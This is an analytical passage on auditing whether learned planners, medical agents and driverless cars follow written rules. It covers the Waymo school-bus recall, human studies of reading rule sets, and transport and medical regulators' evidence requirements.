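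The designer also knew which rules the regulator would test again, and raised the penalties for breaking them. This is a reasonable way to improve a robot but a weaker audit, for the same reason that the stop-line penalty in Tartu was a poor guide to red-light violations in another simulator. A regulator could strengthen the audit by holding back some of the test situations, or by writing the second set of rules independently of the first. Sakano and colleagues clearly state that *ROVER* leaves open which situations to test and how to find rare failures.

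### Comparing violation rates

Results from a video game and a slow indoor robot are weak evidence of how often learned planners break traffic rules on roads. Two of the driving experiments described earlier are closer to real driving, although both used simulated traffic. Dagda and colleagues' model (2026) failed 2.4% of its rule checks after training, and the car in *SanDRA* (2025) met all its conditions in about 70% of time steps.

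Those two figures can't be ranked because one is a share of rule checks and the other is a share of moments at which several conditions had to hold at once. *ROVER* uses a third unit, the share of whole runs without a violation. The choice of unit can greatly change the reported result. If a drive involves 100 independent rule checks and the car has a 2.4% chance of failing each one, only about 9% of drives will be free of violations, so a developer could truthfully report either 97.6% or 9% compliance.

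A car that starts a run too close to the vehicle ahead, as *SanDRA*'s usually did, breaks a rule before it makes a decision. A fair count would separate violations the planner causes from those present at the start, and would record how quickly the planner corrects the initial ones.

Comparing these numbers with a rate for human drivers would make them easier to interpret, provided that the same monitor processes the human drivers' logs. People who follow the advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front leave 40 metres at 20 m/s. Under the first set of RSS parameters given earlier, the required gap at that speed is 43.2 metres, so a monitor would count these careful drivers as constantly violating the rule. A planner trained to keep 44 metres would have a much lower violation rate, mostly because of the choice of parameters.

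### Medical agents and written protocols

An auditor can test a language-model agent that triages patients or orders drugs in the same way. The written protocol supplies the rules, and the log consists of the patient's record and everything the agent looked up, ordered or wrote. Here are four invented cases under the metformin guidance:

| eGFR | Already taking metformin | What the agent does | Verdict |
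|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | yes | Renews the prescription | Violation |
| 38 | no | Starts metformin | Departure from a recommendation |
| 41, down from 50 | yes | Renews the prescription | Unclear from the order alone |
| 72 | no | Starts metformin | The kidney rule does not apply |

A single departure rate would count the first two cases equally, although only the first breaks an absolute ban. In the third case, a monitor can check whether the agent wrote a paragraph weighing the benefits and risks, but a language model can write a sensible paragraph that has no effect on its decision. A clinician would have to judge whether the decision was sound.

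Suppose the test set has 1,000 patients and 20 of them have an eGFR below 30. An agent that ignored kidney function and prescribed metformin to everybody would still comply with the absolute ban in 98% of cases. If an agent makes no mistakes on those 20 patients, the auditor can be 95% confident only that its violation rate among such patients is below about 14%. Running each of those 20 patients 50 times is worth doing because a language model can respond differently to the same input, but the 1,000 results still cover only 20 patients.

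Protocols also prescribe an order of steps. Suppose a triage protocol requires an agent to repeat an abnormal blood pressure reading before sending a patient home. An agent that skips the second reading may still reach the right decision. A test that scores only the final triage category would miss the omission, but a monitor could detect it by checking the whole log against an "until" rule, which forbids sending the patient home until the reading has been repeated. High diagnostic accuracy is therefore not evidence that an agent follows a protocol.

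### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis are the best-documented case of a deployed system breaking a simple written rule. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus. The fleet was then covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. On 3 December, NHTSA (2025) sent Waymo a formal request for information.

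Most of the early chronology comes from the recall report that Waymo filed with NHTSA:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo begins to release the software with the fault, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on while the stop arm is out |
| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo's cars collect 12 citations connected with the fault |
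| 17 October | The regulator opens its preliminary evaluation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to install a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E084, which covers 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car in Austin passes a loading school bus after a remote agent's wrong answer |
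| 6 November 2026 | The regulator opens recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 vehicles |

The recall came after the repair because Waymo owns all the cars and could update them itself.

The cars left too early because of an existing feature meant to keep them from impeding priority vehicles. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that release, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road. The fix stopped the software from prioritising clearing the road over staying stopped for the bus.

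A clean record from July would therefore have been weak evidence about September, even if nobody had changed the school bus rule. An auditor could ask a developer to replay recorded bus encounters through each new release and check every one with a monitor. Replay suits this rule better than rules about merging or overtaking, because a stopped bus does not react much to the car.

Waymo's engineers found the fault through the company's own monitoring in October, while analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses with the stop arm out. Field monitoring also detected the 22 September event, which did not lead to a citation.

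The incidents continued after the fix. The Austin school district had documented 19 when it asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Tanya Topka, who directs the regulator's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Waymo asking whether it had complied with the district's request and whether it planned a recall. By late January the district had counted 23 incidents, and Education Week reported that the violations had continued after the recall.

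The incident on 12 January looks different from the fault in the recall. If the software accepted the remote agent's wrong answer, the new ranking of rules could not have prevented the incident, because the school bus rule would no longer have applied. According to the NTSB, the car was coming from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, one of them after following the Waymo car. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and this incident may not be typical of the others.

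Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the filing does not include the rates. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes the company's chief safety officer as saying in December that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Waymo also reported no collisions from the school bus fault. Both facts matter for safety, but neither measures how often the cars obey the school bus law.

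The regulator opened the November 2026 query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It could lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

The finding that most incidents came after the fix is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it gives a share of incidents and not a rate. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete. If there had been four incidents in those nine weeks and six in the next 36 school weeks, most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 60%. The actual rate could have risen or fallen. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026)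 notes that the regulator has marked the total number of incidents as confidential, and a rate would also require the number of buses the cars met.

Public documents do not show which component failed in the later incidents. The cars may have missed the signals, remote agents may have given more wrong answers, or the new ranking may not have covered every situation. To tell these explanations apart for each incident, an investigator would need the predicates in the car's log, the remote agent's replies and the rule that released the car.

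Waymo replied to the query that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports the same claim and adds that the query covers nearly three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act on it, and Waymo's first known event led to none. The period since March also includes the summer holidays. Waymo could greatly strengthen its claim by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars have met since March and how many they passed, with cameras on the buses as a check. If its cars had met 3,000 stopped buses and passed none, the violation rate would probably be below 0.1%.

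## What people find when they read the rules

A monitor can check a log against a rule, but a person still has to decide whether the rule is right. With the school bus tree, a reader can easily predict that the car will stop for an extended stop arm. A reader who knows North Carolina law can also see that the rule letting the car leave before the bus has moved is wrong. It takes more care to notice that the tree has no test for divided roads, because the omission isn't marked on the page. In experiments, people have been fairly good at predicting outputs and much less reliable at finding mistakes and omissions.

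### A price formula with a flaw

In four preregistered experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Some people also saw the model's formula, while for others the model was a black box. The simpler of two formulas was

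price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

People who saw this formula were clearly better than everyone else at predicting the model's output. In the first experiment, the gap was about 0.9 standard deviations, going by the reported test statistics.

The formula ignores how many bedrooms the bathrooms serve. It prices a one-bedroom apartment of 726 square feet with three bathrooms at about $1.5 million, which is $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. If a readable formula helped people catch mistakes, those who saw it should have moved further away from this price. In three of the four experiments they stayed closer to it (effects in standard deviations, again from the test statistics):

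| Experiment | People | Set-up | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Corrected the mistake less, by 0.2 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | Corrected it less, by 0.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Corrected it less without the warning, by 0.4; no significant difference with it |

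Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment fits that explanation, since a one-line warning removed the difference.

These effects are small, and they come from laypeople who used a price formula for one apartment at a time. An auditor can examine what a formula does in general, as the researchers did when they designed the test. They read the coefficient for bathrooms, saw that the formula would overprice apartments with too many, and used this flaw to choose the unusual apartments. They say this would have been harder with a black box.

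### Longer rules and harder questions

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how the length and layout of a rule set affect its readers. Their rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and met the other criteria. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether changing one fact would change the verdict on a recommendation.

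| Change | Effect on time, medicines | Effect on time, foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more newly defined concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Writing the concepts out in place instead of naming them | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| A "what if" question instead of a prediction | +21.0 s | +13.7 s |

The last row comes from the experiment on length, where extra lines had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two settings. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which one.

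None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy, even when a rule set grew from two lines to ten. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy first, so the added difficulty probably made them slower instead. The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiment on length, the odds of a right answer were lower for "what if" questions than for predictions, by 76% for medicines and 82% for foods. A 76% drop in the odds means that a reader who got 95% of predictions right would get only about 82% of "what if" questions right. Auditors often ask such questions, for example whether the car would still stop if the bus's lights failed.

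The finding about named concepts is awkward for anyone who writes rules with predicates, because each predicate, such as "precedes" in the German distance rule, adds a definition for the reader to look up.

### Rules that still allow a loss

The closest test of whether people notice a missing rule is *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), in which 62 people read sets of rules for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. The robot had to bring a flag home without running into opponents, who stood still. For each set, participants decided whether every plan that followed the rules would win, no plan could follow them all, or some plan could follow them all and still lose, which would mean that the set lacked a necessary rule.

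Participants chose correctly 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They judged sound rules correctly more often than not (d = 0.82, where d is the difference in standard deviations), but were wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a loss (d = −1.12). Siu and colleagues suggest that participants stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. Such a plan shows that the rules can work, but a reviewer must rule out every losing plan before approving them.

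The researchers presented the rules as formulas, indented English or decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy, though many participants preferred the English. Format may matter more for other tasks. Lage and colleagues cite a credit-scoring study in which people were more accurate with decision tables than with other formats, and the TCAS II reviewers also did better with tables than with formulas.

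Experience with formal logic helped a little. The 13 participants who knew it well were very confident in their answers, but no more confident when right than when wrong. An auditor's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to whether a specification is complete. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that described temporal logic as interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

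Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also called *STL*, tried to improve these results by making people work through examples. The 55 participants chose between two answers and were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Before answering, two groups had to draw either three winning routes to approve the rules or one losing route to reject them. These groups took 36 and 40 minutes on average, compared with 20 for the control group, but their scores of 66% and 67% were not significantly different from the control group's 62%. This time, people did not do significantly worse on unsound rules than on sound ones, so the bias towards approval may depend on the set-up.

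In one promising approach, a participant imagined that the robot wanted to be caught, then looked for a way the rules would allow it. A solver does much the same when it searches for a counterexample, provided someone has defined what counts as a loss. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show reviewers such edge cases. They also suggest testing lawyers and compliance officers, whose jobs involve looking for loopholes.

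### Clinicians and language models

Studies with clinicians are less direct evidence because they mostly test explanations of a model's advice rather than rules that a person can read in full. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Biased AI advice with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. That drop includes the effect of the advice itself, so it does not show that the explanations reduced accuracy.

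In a study of 259 clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that hiding inaccurate predictions reduced the harm they did, but clinicians became more likely to undertreat patients. The missing predictions may have reassured them. A reader who finds no rule for a situation could make a similar mistake by assuming that the rule writers had considered it and decided that it needed none.

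Experience seems to change how clinicians use an explanation, but the evidence conflicts on who benefits. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports that senior clinicians checked the model's logic against the patient data, while juniors relied more on the display. With the tool, accuracy was 24 points higher for five seniors and 13 points lower for three juniors. Neither difference was significant, and a sample of eight is too small to show much. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites conflicting earlier work by Gaube and colleagues, in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly.

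A language model could help people read rules by answering questions about them or pointing to the relevant passage, but a study of physicians gives reason for caution. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians were more accurate with a model that cited its sources, but the paper concludes that a citation meant to prompt checking can instead replace it. The experiment did not test a model without citations, so it cannot isolate their effect.

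*SemTree* (2026) uses a language model to answer the question at each node of a written tree. One tree covers a Chinese shopping site's policy on products claimed to increase height. The model checks whether a listing explicitly describes growing taller and, if so, whether an exemption concerning minors applies. When the system missed a violation, a reviewer could find the node responsible and change its answer without affecting the policy's other clauses. The software recorded the rule version, the evidence and the reviewer's identity. This makes a known error easy to correct, but the case studies started from listings with a known correct label, so they do not measure how often a reviewer would notice an error unprompted.

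### The asthma rule

A strong example in favour of readable models comes from the 1990s, when researchers used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for Healthcare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the methods produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

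Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but in the records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of patients with asthma would die if they stayed at home, that intensive care lowers this to 5%, and that 10% of other patients die. The records would contain only the 5% and the 10%, so a system that learned from them would rate patients with asthma as low-risk and send them home, where four times as many would die.

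Testing the rule on more records of the same kind would have supported it, since the same treatment decisions shaped all of them, so a person had to read the rule and object. The researchers also had a neural network that predicted deaths more accurately, but they decided not to use it on patients because it could have learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody would find.

The mistake was unusually easy to spot because a single short rule contradicted something every doctor knows. A slightly wrong threshold for an unfamiliar blood test would be much harder to catch, and so would the same asthma pattern if it were spread over 20 branches of a tree. The aviation experts who found errors in the TCAS II tables had a similar advantage over the people in the grid experiments, because they already knew what the device was supposed to do.

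### Which personal data the trees use

A reader can also check a model's inputs, which matters where privacy law restricts them. In *Governance by Evidence*, Veskoukis and Kalles (2025) did this for published research on decision trees. They started with 19,405 search results and used a language model to find abstracts that clearly named a tree's inputs, with human checks on samples. This left 596 papers and 1,749 inputs, including 278 about health, 210 about behaviour, 179 about children and 94 about finances.

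The language model then compared the inputs with passages from 13 EU and US legal frameworks, such as the GDPR and the health privacy law HIPAA. It classified the input as covered by the framework in 2,713 of 9,256 input-framework pairs. One input can appear in several pairs, so this is not the share of inputs that the law regulates. The last check had excluded another 4,090 papers because their abstracts did not clearly name a valid input, and Veskoukis and Kalles treat their counts as lower bounds.

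Developers could list the inputs of a neural network in the same way. A tree's advantage is that a reader can see which inputs it actually tests, and where. It may test many fewer than it is given. The trees in Farooq and Iqbal's drones used only 32 to 38 of the 50 available inputs. A reader cannot find this in a survey of abstracts. A list of inputs also doesn't show when one of them stands in for something else, as a postcode can for ethnicity.

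### Reading part of a large tree

The rule sets in these experiments were small. The longest in the study by Lage and colleagues had ten lines plus definitions, while each drone tree has about 1,800 leaves. Reading one tree at a minute per path would take 30 hours. Some paths contain 15 tests, but *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites a suggested limit of five to nine on the length of explanation people can understand. A computer can check every path for gaps, conflicts or a stated danger, but it can't object to a rule as the doctors did.

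Farooq and Iqbal propose reading only the 8 to 15 nodes that lead to a likely collision. This makes the task manageable and is a sensible place to start, but each set of nodes is less than 1% of the tree, and the selection can miss serious mistakes.

The wrong decision may come earlier than the crash. The car with the 35-metre braking rule made its mistake when it held its speed at 36 metres. By the time it hit the bus, it was already braking, which was the right action by then. An auditor who looked only at the braking branch would find nothing wrong. In a large tree, the branch that caused the crash could be hundreds of nodes away.

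The selection also depends on the risk estimates. The asthma rule predicted low risk, so an auditor who read only the paths to high-risk predictions would never have seen it. Missing rules cause the same problem. If a tree has no test for school buses, encounters with them end up in leaves that mostly cover ordinary driving. A leaf with one dangerous case in 1,000 has a low average risk, so the same auditor would skip it.

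Auditors can reduce these risks by tracing each simulated crash back several steps and by reading some leaves at random. If they read 60 random leaves and all are correct, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the leaves are wrong. In one drone's tree, that could still be about 90 wrong leaves. This assumes they recognise every wrong leaf they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to about 180 leaves.

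## What transport and medical regulators accept as evidence

Regulators can't read a tree with 1,800 leaves any faster than other people can, and most of them don't ask for one. They ask the manufacturer to show that the system behaves safely, and they differ in how much of its design they also want to see:

| Regime | What it asks for on decision logic | What it asks for on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
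| UN rules on automated driving | A description of the system and its limits | Simulation, track and road tests, then monitoring in service |
| EU approval of driverless vehicles | A description of functions and control strategies | Tests, then monitoring in service |
| Britain's draft safety principles | Nothing | Careful and competent driving |
| US federal vehicle law | Nothing | Mostly crash reports and defect investigations after sale |
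| Aviation software | For critical functions, requirements traced down to the code | Tests against every requirement |
| US exemption for clinical decision support | A basis that a clinician can review | No submission to the regulator |
| US review of insulin controllers | Software requirements and design documents | Clinical data |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The general logic and main design choices | Test results and automatic logs |

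### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving, in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places that approve vehicles before sale, such as the EU and Japan, which recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes global technical regulations as non-binding templates that each country can choose to put into its own law.

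Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in roughly a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force at the end of that period, about 30 January 2027.

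Both versions require a safety case, a safety management system and monitoring of the vehicles in service. Auditors inspect the safety management system, which is the set of processes a manufacturer uses to control risk from development to the end of a vehicle's life. At a UN session in March, Japan's representative said the drafts rely more on these three requirements than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

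The draft global regulation would require an automated driving system to "comply with traffic rules in accordance with the application of relevant law" in the area where it operates. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, quotes and objects to this clause. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, whereas traffic laws vary between states and often call for judgement, so the Alliance argues that a federal standard cannot simply refer to them. The Alliance would prefer a general requirement that the system pose no unreasonable risk.

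The Alliance is right that the clause leaves difficult decisions unmade. It makes every vague phrase in the local traffic code part of the requirement, so somebody still has to decide how many metres are "sufficient". But a test of unreasonable risk would be a poor substitute for the school bus law. If a car passed a hundred stopped school buses without hitting a child, its manufacturer could argue that the risk was low, even though the car broke the law every time.

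The Alliance also says that nobody could regulate a different software version for each jurisdiction. Judging by the school bus laws, one version could simply look up the release condition for the state it is in. The difficulty would then be keeping the list of conditions up to date, and the Alliance accepts that a safety management system should support this.

Manufacturers must describe the conditions under which the system is meant to operate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic among these conditions. The draft sets no numerical performance thresholds and requires no particular technology, so a manufacturer could seek approval for a single neural network that handles everything from processing camera images to choosing the action.

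In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN group examine such end-to-end systems (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Japan is concerned that it is hard to see how these systems reach decisions, reproduce what they did, or find the cause of an accident. It wants the group to identify the issues first, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the text. The rules do not currently require developers to provide readable logic, but this work could lead to such a duty.

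### "Shall", "shall aim to" and "shall be designed to"

The wording of a requirement affects what evidence a manufacturer needs. UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver assistance systems that steer and brake while the driver stays responsible. It uses "shall" for a result the system must achieve and "shall aim to" for one it may not always achieve. It uses "shall be designed to" where tests cannot easily cover the requirement, so the assessor inspects the design instead.

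A track test can establish whether a car stops for a stationary vehicle, so "shall" is reasonable there, but no series of tests could cover every traffic sign in every country. An assessor could instead examine how the system determines which country it is in and which signs it looks for. A written rule set is most useful as evidence in such cases, because the assessor has to examine the design anyway and can compare each rule with the law.

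The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, says that traffic rules vary so much that compliance "might not be fully achievable" for manoeuvres that the system starts or the driver confirms. The driver is expected to make up for this. An automated taxi has no driver, which helps explain why the draft global regulation uses an unqualified "shall" for traffic rules.

The draft also says that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and that when a collision is unavoidable the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The Alliance calls the first requirement unachievable because sensors can be blocked and other road users are unpredictable. That objection is weaker than it looks, because a car that another driver hits has not necessarily caused the collision. But it is difficult to decide who caused a collision, and the regulation gives no formula for it.

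### The competent and careful driver

The UN regulation's general standard requires a system to be no less safe than a "competent and careful human driver". The Alliance, a carmakers' group, says that nobody has defined this baseline, and Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, calls the comparison insufficient without objective criteria.

A guidance document will add only a little detail. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises one draft, under which manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the comparison, and no single approach is presumed better than another. One manufacturer might build a mathematical model of a good driver and compare reaction times, while another might list the behaviours of a good driver and test for each. Two safety cases for the same car could therefore reach the same conclusion from evidence that an assessor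 can't compare.

The UN forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If Regulation No. 185 enters into force in January, the first applicants could be working from a draft of the guidance.

Monitoring in service might eventually provide firmer numbers. The European Commission presented research to the UN group on indicators that could warn of danger before a crash. In data on human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time left before a collision did so with an AUC of 0.832. The German safe-distance rule also uses distance to the vehicle ahead. A manufacturer that has already written the rule as a formula could use it to monitor its whole fleet and report how the margins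 change.

### Road rules in the EU, Britain and the United States

The EU acted before the UN, and its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers must describe the system's functions and control strategies, and the approval authority assesses that description as well as test results. This comes closer than the UN text to requiring readable logic, but a control strategy can be as general as "the vehicle adapts its speed to the traffic", which no auditor could check against a log.

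A footnote in the regulation's annexes gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative target for bringing such a vehicle to market, though manufacturers may use other measures. Even with no deaths, it would take about 30 million hours of operation to be 95% confident of meeting this target. A fleet that covers two million miles a week at an average of 20 miles an hour would need almost six years, and its software would change many times in that time. An authority that has to decide before the vehicles go on sale can't wait for this evidence, so it needs some argument about the design.

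Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to be capable of driving itself "safely and legally" before the government authorises it. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), published in June, sets out ten draft principles for judging this. The first is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code. Others cover control of the vehicle, hazards, weather, predictability and vulnerable road users.

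All ten principles concern what the vehicle does or the conditions in which it operates. The Department for Transport considered adding a principle on explainability but decided that other parts of the regime could deal with it better. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Deployments in Britain will be too small for some years to give statistically meaningful results, and collision figures are available only after the decision to authorise.

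Officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use for people. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping, with a driver good enough to enter examiner training as the benchmark. Examiners can pass a person after less than an hour on the road because they can assume that somebody who stops correctly for one school bus understands the rule. A neural network may have learned something narrower, like the driving policy in Tartu that drove around the stop line. Regulators therefore need to test a machine's behaviour in many more situations than a person's, or examine its design to justify testing fewer.

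The first principle will also need to be adapted carefully for automated cars, because the Highway Code mixes legal duties with advice, such as the rule on mirrors. The draft doesn't specify which of the Code's rules an automated car may disregard.

The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the general vehicle standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, steps in afterwards if it suspects a defect. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked for views on the global regulation to inform the US position, but Sidley expects that the US will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and on obeying the laws of several jurisdictions. Comments are open until 31 July 2027.

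In the EU, an authority must examine a vehicle's safety case before approving the vehicle. Consumer Reports warns that if a self-certification system adopted safety cases without this review, a manufacturer could write its own, judge it adequate and put the car on the road. Safety cases would then become "unreviewed self-attestations", so Consumer Reports wants the agency or an independent expert to assess them.

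It also asks that incident reports include the miles driven and whether the vehicle had remote assistance. The miles would turn incident counts into rates, and the record of assistance would help to distinguish a faulty rule from a wrong answer by a remote agent, as in Austin. The UN group has also begun to discuss remote support. A British paper from October distinguishes remote assistance, where a person supplies information while the system keeps driving, from remote driving, where the person takes over the driving.

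### Aviation

Under the DO-178C standard, aviation regulators expect the makers of critical software to trace requirements to code in both directions, test the code against those requirements and measure the test coverage. The standard sets more objectives for software whose failure could do more harm, from 26 at Level D to 71 at Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic.

A small decision tree fits this standard easily, because an engineer can trace every path to a requirement. Large rule sets fit it less well than their form suggests. An engineer could trace the 1.5 million lines that Boniol and colleagues generated for ACAS Xu to the lookup tables, entry by entry, but even a complete trace would not explain why the advice in a particular situation is to turn left. To learn that, an auditor would have to examine the model and costs from which the designers calculated the tables.

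### Decision support that a clinician can review

Medical law in the United States contains a real reward for readable logic. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reissued in January 2026, explains when a program that advises clinicians is not a medical device and so needs no FDA review. The program has to meet four criteria, which come from a 2016 law:

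1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so does not have to rely primarily on it.

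The metformin alert is a good candidate. It uses a single laboratory result and addresses the prescriber, who can compare the threshold of 30 with the FDA's own advice. The 2022 guidance was a problem for alerts like this one because it called for software to offer options rather than a single course of action. In the new version, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

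Even a simple rule fails the first criterion if it uses continuous glucose data. The FDA treats one blood glucose result as medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern. A sensor that measures every five minutes produces 288 readings a day. A doctor can judge a single result directly, but would more or less have to repeat the software's analysis to check a trend it found in 288 readings.

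The three-rule insulin pump described earlier is therefore a medical device, even though anyone can read its rules in ten seconds. It would still be one if it used a different kind of input, because it changes the dose itself instead of advising a professional. Readability helps only with the fourth criterion, and a program has to meet all four.

The fourth criterion doesn't strictly require readable rules either. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's logic or method in plain language, along with the data behind it and the validation results. A neural network that works from laboratory results might qualify if it gives clinicians enough information to reach an independent judgement. Clinicians might not exercise that judgement, however. People who could see every term of the apartment price formula corrected its obvious mistake less often than people who couldn't. The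 exemption depends on whether the software enables professionals to judge independently, and doesn't require anyone to measure how often they do.

### Insulin controllers and the EU AI Act

The FDA created a category for automated insulin controllers in 2019, when it authorised Tandem's Control-IQ. A manufacturer in this category must submit clinical data, a study of whether people can use the controller correctly, and evidence that treatment stays safe if the controller loses its connection to the sensor or pump. Developers can do some of the earlier testing on simulated patients, since the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials.

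Brown and colleagues (2019) tested Control-IQ, an automated insulin-dosing system, in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. Among the 112 people who used it, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71%. It stayed at 59% among the 56 people in the comparison group. A trial like this tests the sensor, pump, dosing rules and user together, which cannot be done by reading the rules.

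It is much weaker evidence about rare faults, because the 112 users provided only about 20,000 days of experience. If a fault never occurred in that time, its rate could still be as high as one in 7,000 days, or about 15 cases a day among 100,000 users. The dose limits described earlier matter for this reason, and an assessor can check them by reading the design. Insulin controllers therefore need evidence from both their use and their design. The FDA's guidance on software submissions asks for the requirements, the architecture and a risk analysis, and for riskier devices also a detailed design specification.

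In the EU, closed-loop insulin systems belong to the highest class of medical device, so an independent body must assess them before sale. If the controller uses AI, the EU AI Act also classes it as high-risk. The manufacturer must document the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises, the training data and the test results. The system must also keep logs automatically. The documents are for assessors and authorities. The Act does not require a model that a person can read in full.

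These duties were originally due to apply to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone that date to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses that are not part of such a product, like recruitment, they agreed to move the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties mostly do not apply to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle approval law.

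The Act's preamble also excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Suppose an engineer writes a dosing tree by hand, and a training algorithm produces exactly the same tree from patient records. The learned tree probably counts as AI under the Act, while the handwritten one probably doesn't. This distinction makes some sense, because the learned tree may contain a rule that nobody chose, like the asthma rule. But both trees give a patient the same dose, and medical device law applies to both.

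### An update that leaves the rules unchanged

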